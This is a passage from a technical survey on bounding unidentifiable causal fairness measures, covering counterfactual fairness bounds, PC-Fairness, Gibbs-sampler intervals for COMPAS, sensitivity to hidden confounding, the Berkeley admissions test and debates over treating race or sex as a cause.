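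The plaintiff received a sample, took PeptAid and developed an ulcer. For people like him, the probability of an ulcer without PeptAid is between 0 and 0.07. The company can therefore prove that its product prevents ulcers on average, and the plaintiff can prove that it very probably caused his. (The numbers are contrived. People who received a free sample were only half as likely to take the product as those who did not.)

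Linear programming works only if the quantity of interest is a weighted sum of the unknown shares. When a graph has several independent background variables, the calculation may multiply unknown shares. An algorithm can then stop at a local optimum and miss the true minimum or maximum. Balke and Pearl warn that this produces false bounds. The interval would be too narrow, and an auditor who relied on it might rule out the true value.

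### Bounds on counterfactual fairness

Two papers applied this approach to fairness in 2019. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, assume no hidden confounding. Counterfactual fairness is unidentifiable for people whose records contain a mediator, such as a teacher's credited improvement in test scores, so they bound it for these people.

Their bounds require no optimisation. Suppose the district bases firing only on the credited improvement. An auditor cannot know what improvement a teacher would have had with a different class, but whatever it was, she would have faced the firing rate that goes with it. Her risk must therefore lie between the lowest and the highest of these rates:

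min_x′ P(Y = 1 | a′, x′) ≤ P(Y_a′ = 1 | X = x, A = a) ≤ max_x′ P(Y = 1 | a′, x′)

If the district fires all and only the teachers whose classes improve poorly, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the auditor learns nothing. The bounds are narrower when the mediator influences the decision less.

To turn bounds into a verdict, Wu, Zhang and Wu choose a tolerance, which they set at 0.05. A decision is fair to a group if the whole interval for the effect of the attribute lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and unfair if the whole interval lies above 0.05 or below −0.05. In all other cases the data do not settle the matter. They tested the rule on 100,000 records from a simulated model with five yes-or-no variables, where the three-step method could supply the true effects:

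| Group | Lower bound | Upper bound | True effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.399 | 0.328 | unfair |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.471 | 0.467 | unfair |
| 3 | −0.082 | 0.147 | −0.038 | undecided |
| 4 | 0.145 | 0.374 | 0.145 | unfair |

The decisions were in fact fair to the third group, but its interval is too wide to establish this.

Such intervals can be wider than necessary because they ignore how often each value of the mediator occurs. Suppose 40 percent of low-level classes and 10 percent of high-level classes improve poorly, and the district fires half of the teachers whose classes improve poorly and a tenth of those whose classes improve well. Half of the teachers whose low-level classes improved poorly therefore lost their jobs. The simple bounds put the risk these teachers would have faced if they had taught high-level classes between 0.1 and 0.5. The upper bound equals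 their actual risk, so class level might have made no difference.

But only 10 percent of all teachers would see poor improvement with high-level classes. Even if all of them were in this group, they would make up a quarter of it, and the group's average risk would be 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. The risk is therefore between 0.1 and 0.2, well below the actual 0.5, so the auditor can conclude that class level mattered.

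*PC-Fairness*, by the same three researchers and Hanghang Tong, obtains such tighter bounds with a linear programme over response types. It also covers path-specific effects and any combination of the reasons why identification can fail. In simulated data without hidden confounding, the paper compares its bounds with those of earlier methods:

| Effect | True value | Earlier bounds | *PC-Fairness* bounds |
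|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific, with a recanting witness | 0.179 | −0.261 to 0.266 | 0.177 to 0.184 |
| Counterfactual fairness, group 1 | 0.344 | 0.088 to 0.505 | 0.088 to 0.505 |
| Counterfactual fairness, group 2 | −0.056 | −0.438 to −0.021 | −0.078 to −0.021 |
| Counterfactual fairness, group 3 | 0.232 | −0.119 to 0.298 | 0.128 to 0.285 |
| Counterfactual fairness, group 4 | 0.080 | −0.210 to 0.207 | 0.011 to 0.150 |

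With a tolerance of 0.1, the earlier bounds do not establish fairness or unfairness in any of the five cases. The new bounds show that the path-specific effect and the treatment of group 3 are unfair and that the treatment of group 2 is fair, but they leave the other two cases undecided.

The improvement was smaller on Adult, a dataset of US census records often used to predict income. The researchers divided people into eight groups by age, education and marital status, and bounded the effect of sex in each. The earlier method found unfairness in three groups and fairness in one, and left four undecided. The linear programme also found unfairness in one of those four.

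### When a hidden confounder makes the bounds useless

*PC-Fairness* also tested a simulated model with a hidden confounder, and the results were very different. For all four groups, the upper bound was exactly 1 higher than the lower bound. For one group, the bounds were −0.455 and 0.545, and the true effect was 0.151.

An interval of width 1 means that the data have ruled out nothing. The effect is a counterfactual probability minus the group's observed rate, which is 0.455 for this group. If the counterfactual probability can be anything from 0 to 1, the effect can be anything from −0.455 to 0.545. The paper presents the fact that every true value fell within its bounds as confirmation of the method, but no true value could have fallen outside them.

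The same thing happens in the teacher example if the district has neither recorded the area nor randomised classes. The effect of a low-level class on the 500 teachers who had high-level ones could then be anything from −0.058 to 0.942. Such an interval always contains zero, so it cannot support a finding of discrimination. The narrow intervals in the other tests, including those for Adult, depend on assuming that nothing unrecorded affects two of the variables.

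The method is also limited because the number of response types grows rapidly, but *PC-Fairness* points out that only the variables that make identification fail need response types. In the teacher example, the firing decision was the only such variable, and everything else came directly from the records.

### Training a classifier to satisfy the bounds

Bounds can also guide the design of a fair classifier. Wu, Zhang and Wu start with any trained classifier and change some of its predictions at random. The probability of a change depends on the prediction and the variables it depends on. They use a linear programme to set these probabilities so that the classifier keeps as much accuracy as possible while both bounds stay within the tolerance for every group. The final classifier is fair under every model that fits the graph and the data.

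They compared this method with two proposals by Kusner and colleagues, using logistic regression and support vector machines, two standard types of classifier. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on test data:

| Method | Simulated data, logistic regression | Simulated data, support vector machine | Adult, logistic regression | Adult, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
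| No fairness constraint | 60.4 | 65.8 | 77.2 | 77.4 |
| Only variables the attribute does not affect | 56.6 | 56.6 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| Error terms from an additive-noise model | 59.7 | 62.5 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Constrained bounds | 62.5 | 62.5 | 69.5 | 69.4 |

The additive-noise method was often more accurate, but it was not fair in the simulated data. With logistic regression, changing the attribute reversed the method's prediction for everybody in one of the four groups. With the constrained classifier, the effect never exceeded 0.049. Using only variables that the attribute does not affect is also fair, but it reduced accuracy more.

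On the Adult data, the constraint lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points compared with the unconstrained classifiers. Part of this loss arises because the constraint guards against every model that fits, including ones that may be far from the truth. Loose bounds also force more changes than necessary, so tighter ones might recover some accuracy. *PC-Fairness* suggests using its linear programme to correct a trained classifier's predictions in a similar way, but leaves this to future work.

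Wu, Zhang and Wu also write that the unconstrained Adult classifiers violate counterfactual fairness, but their figures support this for only some of the four groups they list. For two of the groups, the intervals with logistic regression are 0 to 0.321 and 0 to 0.523, so the result is undecided under their rule.

### Sampling models that fit the data

A decision with five yes-or-no causes has more than 4 billion response types, far too many for a linear programme. Rho and colleagues show that a model with far fewer background values can still reproduce both the records and any one fairness measure. To find how many values are enough for a c-component, they count the combinations of values that its variables and their direct causes can take, then add one. For this decision, the total is 2⁶ + 1 = 65. The first 64 values are enough to match the records, and the extra one lets the model match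 the fairness measure too.

This saving has a cost. A response type already specifies how a person would react to everything, so only the shares are unknown. With 65 unlabelled values, the equations are unknown too, and the problem is no longer linear. Rho and colleagues therefore explore the possible models with a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm that repeatedly redraws one part of a model while holding the rest fixed:

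1. Give everyone in the data a random background value, and choose equations that reproduce their records.
2. For each person, draw a new background value from those that could have produced their record under the current model.
3. Choose new random equations and adjust them to match the records and the new background values.
4. Count how many people have each background value, and draw a new distribution P(U) based on these counts.
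5. Compute the fairness measure from the resulting model, then return to step 2.

Each round produces a complete structural causal model, so the analyst can compute any counterfactual from it, including nested ones. In their study of real data, Rho and colleagues discarded the first 2,000 rounds, kept the next 4,000 and reported the range containing the middle 95 percent of the values. If several causal graphs are plausible, the method samples from each and pools the results.

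The first test of the method used 50,000 simulated records with four yes-or-no variables: an attribute, a confounder, a mediator and a decision. The true model had no hidden confounding, but the analysis allowed for two hidden confounders because the data could not exclude them. The 95 percent intervals for the direct, indirect and spurious effects all contained the true values. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from a single dataset and wide intervals easily contain the true values.

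### The COMPAS intervals

Rho and colleagues then applied the sampler to the recidivism scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk-assessment tool. They reduced every variable to two values. A score above 5 counts as high, and the attributes are being African-American, being over 30 and being male. Charge degree and number of prior offences are the other variables. Each attribute has its own causal graph, which the researchers derived partly from the data and partly from background knowledge. The main results are these 95 percent intervals:

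| Attribute | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | Gap in the sampled models | Gap in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 0 | 0.235 to 0.277 | 0.235 to 0.277 | 0.254 |
| Age | 0.033 to 0.451 | −0.111 to −0.035 | −0.261 to 0.316 | −0.340 to −0.141 | −0.202 |
| Sex | 0 | −0.020 to 0.166 | −0.128 to 0.152 | 0.007 to 0.087 | 0.063 |

The gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of high scores. It equals the spurious effect plus the indirect effect minus the direct effect, because the direct effect in the table runs in the opposite direction, from the second value of the attribute to the first.

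For race, the direct and indirect effects are zero by assumption, regardless of the data, because the causal graph has no directed path from race to the score. The spurious effect must then equal the whole observed gap of 0.254, which anyone can calculate from the records without a causal model.

Rho and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as how much a person's chance of a high score would have risen if that person had been African-American. In their graph, changing someone's race does not change the score. The finding is that African-American defendants receive high scores more often, but if the graph is right, this is not an effect of race. They still consider it unfair, because an algorithm might use or infer a postcode that is associated with race.

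The paper's text and table give different intervals for the direct effect of age because they start from different baselines. The text gives −0.235 to 0.001 for making people under 30 older, and the table gives 0.033 to 0.451 for making people over 30 younger. Both suggest that being older directly lowers the score, which is the paper's conclusion. However, the paper's interval for the direct effect of being over 30 in the whole population is −0.004 to 0.098, which is almost entirely positive, so the direction of the effect remains uncertain.

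For sex, the graph excludes a direct effect, and the intervals for the other two effects include zero. The intervals for two subgroups of women, however, exclude zero. Being a man would have raised the probability of a high score by between 0.079 and 0.474 for women with at most two prior offences and a misdemeanour charge, and lowered it by between 0.020 and 0.408 for women with more than two prior offences and a felony charge. These effects would partly cancel in an average over all women.

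### Two reasons for a wide interval

An interval can be wide because several models fit the data equally well, or because the sample is too small to estimate the observed rates precisely. More records of the same kind reduce only the uncertainty from sampling.

The teachers' interval of 15.5 to 21.4 percent does not account for sampling error in the district's firing rates. The rate of 0.25 for low-level classes in high-income areas comes from only 100 teachers. In a district of 1,000 teachers, sampling error of about 7 percentage points at each end would widen the interval to roughly 8 to 29 percent. With 100,000 teachers and the same rates, it would be about 15 to 22 percent. Adding more teachers cannot make it narrower than 15.5 to 21.4 percent.

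Bellot and Dhir found the same pattern in a test with two yes-or-no variables and no assumed graph. They trained a neural network on simulated causal models to produce intervals directly from a dataset. The average width of the intervals fell from 0.70 with 10 records to 0.64 with 200, and then only to 0.63 with 400. A Gibbs sampler's intervals averaged 0.92 with 10 records and also reached 0.63 with 400, but the sampler took about 1.5 seconds per dataset, compared with 25 milliseconds for the network. Most of the remaining width comes from the lack of identification.

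The COMPAS intervals combine both kinds of uncertainty, as the table partly shows. The records determine the gap between groups, so the sampled models should all have nearly the same gap. Its interval is about 4 points wide for race but 20 points wide for age, which suggests that many of the sampled models for age reproduced the records poorly. Rho and colleagues also report that the sampler did not converge when they examined people under 30 with few prior offences. Some of the width of the age intervals may therefore come from the algorithm.

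A 95 percent interval from a sampler also differs from bounds because it leaves out 5 percent of the sampled models. How often each kind of model appears in the sample depends on the prior distribution, the weights the analyst gave to the models before seeing any data. Bellot and Dhir prove that data never change the relative weights of models that fit equally well, so within the bounds the prior alone determines which answers look probable, even with unlimited data.

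The teachers in high-income areas show how this can mislead. For those who taught high-level classes and kept their jobs, the bounds on the risk of being fired had they taught low-level classes are 19.6 and 26.8 percent. With a flat prior over the four types of teacher and unlimited data, the 95 percent interval would be 19.8 to 26.6 percent. That interval would exclude the risk under the original firing system, which is exactly 19.6 percent.

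An analyst can avoid this by reporting the lowest and highest sampled values instead. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim report such 100 percent intervals in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021), which introduced the kind of sampler that Rho and colleagues use. In one simulation, the interval ran from 0.115 to 0.369, and the true probability was 0.187. The extremes of a finite sample can still lie inside the true bounds, so the sampler may need more rounds to reach them.

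### When an interval is enough for a verdict

A measure that cannot be identified can still support a conclusion if its whole interval lies on one side of the relevant threshold. The auditor of the teachers cannot determine exactly how many of the 471 would have lost their jobs, but the number is between 73 and 101. Allowing for sampling error widens the interval to 8 to 29 percent, which still excludes zero.

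The lower bound is well above zero because the firing rates in high-income areas differ so much between class levels. Without a difference in rates, an auditor can conclude much less. In the earlier example of two systems that no experiment can distinguish, the bounds on the probability that a refused person would have been accepted with the other attribute are 0 and 1.

An undecided result leaves open whether the decisions are fair, and what an auditor should do next depends on why it is undecided. If the range is wide mostly because of sampling error, more records will help. If it is wide mostly because of hidden confounding, the auditor needs to measure the confounder or randomise the attribute. For questions about the decisions the same person would receive under both attribute values, even a perfect experiment may leave a range, and only an assumption about the mechanism can narrow it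 further.

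## When the causal graph or the attribute is in dispute

The range of 73 to 101 teachers, like every exact figure before it, depends on the causal graph. The identification algorithms take the graph as given, so an analyst who leaves out an arrow or points one the wrong way still gets a formula and a number.

Suppose an analyst reversed the arrow between area and class level, giving A → C. This would make no sense for schools, but if A were religion and C the neighbourhood, people could reasonably disagree about which affects the other. With the arrow reversed, area would be a mediator instead of a confounder, and the total effect of a low-level class would be the difference between the observed firing rates, 0.058 − 0.058 = 0. Under the original graph it is 0.086. The records fit both graphs equally well, because each graph has an arrow between every pair of variables and so implies no independence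 that the data could contradict.

Leaving out a two-headed arrow can distort the results as much. In the ratings example, the regression estimate of the direct effect of a high-level class was −1 instead of 4 when test scores and ratings shared a hidden cause. An auditor whose graph lacks the arrow X ↔ Y would therefore report that the district slightly penalises teachers of strong classes, when it favours them. The estimated total effect would still be 9 points, because the regression overstates the effect of test scores by enough to offset the error in the direct effect.

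### Sensitivity to hidden confounding

An early attempt to measure this kind of damage came from Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*. They returned to the American law students and compared two models. In Model A, race affects earlier grades and entrance exam scores, grades affect exam scores, and the two error terms are independent. Model B is the same except that the error terms have a correlation p, which represents a hidden common cause. The data cannot reveal p, so the analyst tries different values:

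1. Fit Model A and train a predictor of first-year grades on its error terms. If Model A is true, this predictor is counterfactually fair.
2. Choose a value of p and fit Model B.
3. Use Model B to compute the grades and exam score each student would have had as a member of another racial group.
4. Calculate the error terms for these new records with Model A's equations, and feed them to the predictor.

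If Model A were true, each student's two predictions would be identical. The average squared difference between them measures how unfair the predictor becomes if Model B is true. An auditor can also find the smallest p that would produce an unacceptable level of unfairness, and ask experts whether that much confounding is plausible.

For the law students, unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from zero, then rose only gradually until p was about 0.9. Kilbertus and colleagues suspected that the initial jump occurred because the model fit the data slightly wrong. They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of British health service staff, where they predicted health from three measures of satisfaction at work. With three error terms, some combinations of correlations are impossible. For example, if one term has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other two, those two must also be correlated.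 The method therefore searches the possible combinations within a chosen limit for the one that produces the most unfairness.

In both datasets, the fair predictor stayed fairer than two ordinary predictors, even with strong confounding. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the ordinary predictors' unfairness was measured by how far their outputs were from the fair predictor's, not by the change in a student's own prediction.

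The ratings example suggests one reason the damage was limited. There the missing arrow distorts the direct effect of class level but not its total effects, so a teacher's error terms stay the same when her class level changes, and a predictor that uses only those terms remains fair. This need not hold for curved equations, which Kilbertus and colleagues allowed. Their analysis also leaves out hidden causes shared by race and the scores, which could distort the total effects too.

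### Auditing with many graphs

Valério and colleagues assume the opposite, that there is no hidden confounding but the arrows are uncertain. With ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10^18 possible acyclic graphs, so they use a causal discovery algorithm, which searches for graphs that fit the data. Such an algorithm usually cannot narrow the search to one graph, because different graphs can imply the same independences. For instance, A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are independent given B, and imply no other independence.

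Their method runs the algorithm on many random resamples of the data and collects every graph that fits as well as the best one. It then fits linear equations to each graph and reports how the switch rates vary from graph to graph. The auditor can also forbid certain arrows. In a simulation with an attribute A and two other variables, X₁ and X₂, the results for a logistic regression classifier were:

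| Restriction on the graph | Share of negative decisions that would switch | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0 to 60.0% |
| Nothing affects A | 57.9% | 50.0 to 66.7% |
| No arrow A → X₁ | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |
| No arrow A → X₂ | 18.4% | 0 to 59.2% |

The answers in the second and third rows both appear fairly certain, but they cannot both be right. Forbidding a single arrow removed almost all of the estimated discrimination and most of the uncertainty. The intervals measure how much the estimate varies across the graphs the auditor allows, so a false restriction can produce a narrow interval around a wrong answer.

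They also trained classifiers to predict reoffending from the records of 6,150 Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, without using race as an input. When the only restriction was that race, age and sex have no causes in the graph, the 100 resamples produced 352 graphs. A gradient-boosting classifier would have switched 28.8 percent of its favourable predictions for white defendants to unfavourable if they had been Black. The 95 percent interval ran from 28.8 to 28.8 percent, which is too narrow to reflect the full uncertainty of an estimate from a test set of 1,230 people. It also leaves out uncertainty about linearity and hidden causes. Rho and colleagues had used a COMPAS graph in which race could not affect the score.

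In the Adult census data, the classifiers seemed fair to women, but with great uncertainty. When Valério and colleagues imposed a similar ordering, the audit found unfairness with high confidence. This result is based on only ten resamples.

### Using only what the graphs agree on

A designer can sometimes avoid choosing among graphs by using the sorting algorithm of Zuo and colleagues to find the variables that the attribute affects in none of the remaining graphs. A predictor that uses only these variables is counterfactually fair whichever of those graphs is true.

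A variable is undecided if the attribute affects it in only some of the graphs. This never happens if the attribute has no causes. To see why, suppose that A affects B, and that B and C have a direct link of unknown direction. There are two cases:

- If A and C have no direct link, an arrow C → B would make B a collider. Colliders of this kind leave a detectable pattern in the data, so the algorithm would have found it. The arrow must therefore be B → C, and A affects C through B.
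- If A and C do have a direct link, it must be A → C, because nothing affects A.

A affects C in both cases, so the designer can exclude C without knowing which way the arrow between B and C points.

In simulations with ten variables, predictors that used only the safe variables had an average error of 1.137, compared with 1.065 for predictors based on the true graph and 0.621 for those that used every variable. Adding the undecided variables to the safe ones lowered the error to 1.031 but made predictions slightly unfair. The simulations started from the correct set of graphs, which a designer would normally have to learn from data.

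In the causal graph that a discovery algorithm learned from real records of 395 students, sex affected only study time, going out and two measures of alcohol consumption. Excluding these four variables raised the error in predicted mathematics grades only from 3.49 to 3.51. Without them, the predictor's measured unfairness was zero, but this depends on the graph being right and on the absence of hidden confounding.

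The assumption that nothing affects the attribute is reasonable for sex but false for class level, which depends on the area. An analyst who made this assumption for the teachers would have to draw the arrow as A → C, which is the same error as in the reversed graph.

### What the Berkeley data can test

The usual analysis of Berkeley's 1973 admissions assumes that no hidden cause affects both an applicant's choice of department and the admission decision. Under that assumption, if sex has no direct effect, we would expect men and women to be admitted at equal rates within each department. The statistician William Kruskal objected in the 1970s that a hidden cause, such as state of residence, could make this analysis wrong.

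Preparation in mathematics could have the same effect. Suppose an engineering department admits 60 percent of well-prepared applicants and 20 percent of others. If 80 percent of the women who apply and 50 percent of the men are well prepared, fair treatment would mean admitting 52 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men, so equal admission rates would hide a penalty for women.

Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, therefore add a two-headed arrow between department and decision. They consider three versions of the hypothesis that the university was fair:

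- the graph has no arrow from sex to the decision;
- changing applicants' sex would not alter the admission rate in any department;
- changing an applicant's sex would not alter the decision on that applicant in any department.

The second version is weaker than the others because effects on different applicants could cancel out. But all three place the same constraints on the observed data, so one test applies to all of them.

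The constraints are Pearl's instrumental-variable inequalities, which a short argument can derive. Let q be the share of all applicants whom department d would admit if they applied there. If sex has no direct effect and shares no hidden cause with the decision, q is the same for men and women. Men who apply to d and get in are among those whom d would admit, so they make up at most a share q of all men. Women who apply to d and fail are among those whom d would reject, so they make up at most 1 − q of all women. Adding the two gives

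P(D = d, admitted | man) + P(D = d, rejected | woman) ≤ 1

and the same holds with the sexes exchanged. If 70 percent of men applied to one department and got in, while 40 percent of women applied there and failed, the sum would be 1.1. No fair model with this graph could produce such figures. An analyst would have to conclude that sex had a direct effect, or give up another assumption, such as the absence of a hidden cause shared by sex and the decision.

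Bhadane and colleagues applied the test to the six largest departments. They started from a flat prior over all possible probabilities, updated it with the data and drew a million samples from the posterior. Every sample satisfied the inequalities. They conclude that the university's fairness is "undecidable" from these data, whereas the original investigators had found no pattern of discrimination.

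The test could not have found unfairness here. None of the six departments attracted more than a third of the applicants of either sex, so the sum could never exceed two thirds, whatever the university decided. Even if it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the figures would have passed the test. A fair model could still reproduce those figures if applicants' hidden qualities determined both their choice of department and the university's decisions in just the right way, though that would be implausible.

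The corresponding bounds are just as uninformative. The largest department admitted 89 of 108 women and 512 of 825 men. With the two-headed arrow in the graph, the effect of being a woman on the chance of admission to that department could be anything from −0.84 to 0.80.

### Can race or sex be a cause?

Some critics object to representing the attribute as a node in the causal graph. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that the causal model of discrimination is wrong because it relies on comparing people who are identical except for race. She calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates an action. In her view, detecting it requires an account of what a racial category consists of and a moral theory of fair treatment.

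Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the argument at modularity, the assumption that one mechanism can change without disturbing the others. The arrow from sex to department choice in the Berkeley graph implies that sex is separate from men's tendency to choose mathematics. They argue that such patterns are part of what being a man or a woman means in our society, so the relation is constitutive rather than causal, like that between a water molecule and its hydrogen atoms. Removing a hydrogen atom does not show how water behaves without it, because what remains is no longer water.

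Their main analogy is religion. One Catholic can stop going to Mass and remain a Catholic. But if all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, the word "Catholic" would mean something else, and being a Catholic might have different effects. A modular graph implies that changing the practice would change nothing else.

If they are right, the problem arises before identification. The natural direct effect at Berkeley requires changing applicants' sex while keeping their choice of department, which has no clear meaning if that choice is part of what sex is. The objection also applies to path-specific methods. As an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) observes, they still switch race at the top of the diagram and only separate its effects more finely.

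The analogy is most convincing for changes to a whole society. But a single complaint concerns one application, and an employer who reads "John" instead of "Joan" does not alter what it means to be a man. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such individual changes are possible, but answer that researchers study individual cases to learn about general causal relations, which they think the graph misrepresents.

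The difficulty does not arise in the teacher example, because a head teacher can reassign classes and because a teacher's school, training and temperament are not part of what it means to have a low-level class.

### Replies to the objection

In 2011 Greiner and Rubin proposed treating the decision-maker's perception of race as the cause. This approach fits experiments in which researchers send employers identical CVs under different names. In the best-known one, CVs with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

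Weinberger (2023) points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that perception cannot simply replace race in the graph. Past discrimination may have denied an applicant the chance to gain qualifications, but the present employer's perception did not cause that. He keeps race as a variable and describes the experiments as changing a signal of race, such as a name. In his view, race can be socially constructed without consisting of its signals.

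Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) ask what a perception of race contains in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. They cite experiments in which Black-sounding names prompted beliefs about income and criminal records, and in which people were more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing was Black. A researcher who compares Black and white defendants "with the same record" must decide whether to count such beliefs as part of the effect of race or to control for them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend this choice, but they do not think empirical tests of discrimination are impossible.

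A newer reply, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025), treats race as a summary of more detailed features, much as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at anything red, one can say that redness causes the pecking, although nobody can make an object red without giving it a particular shade. The analyst chooses which features make up race and states them in a separate, more detailed model. Modularity then has to hold only within each model, not between race and its components.

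A summary such as race works as a cause only if different ways of changing it have roughly the same effect. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a CV and replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, might both shift an employer's belief about the applicant's race, but by different amounts. "The effect of race" would then have no single value, even for an analyst who knew every equation in the causal model.

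A US Supreme Court case shows how a finding of discrimination can depend on the stated model. An employer fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. More data about the employer could not settle which comparison is right, a question that Mossé and colleagues regard as partly moral.

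These replies do not support the same fairness definitions. The table lists which definitions have a clear meaning under each reading of the attribute, but it does not show whether data can identify them.

| What changes | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker's perception | yes | no | only with the rest of the record held fixed |
| A signal, such as a name | yes, through that signal | no | only with the rest of the record held fixed |
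| The features that a stated model counts as the attribute | yes | yes, if the mediators are not among those features | yes, if the model specifies what else would change |
| A teacher's class level | yes | yes | yes |

The first two readings make counterfactual fairness easier to test. An applicant's qualifications exist before the employer sees her name, so the employer's perception does not affect them, and mediators in the record are no longer a problem. But these readings also make the criterion much weaker, because it ignores any barriers that kept her from gaining qualifications.
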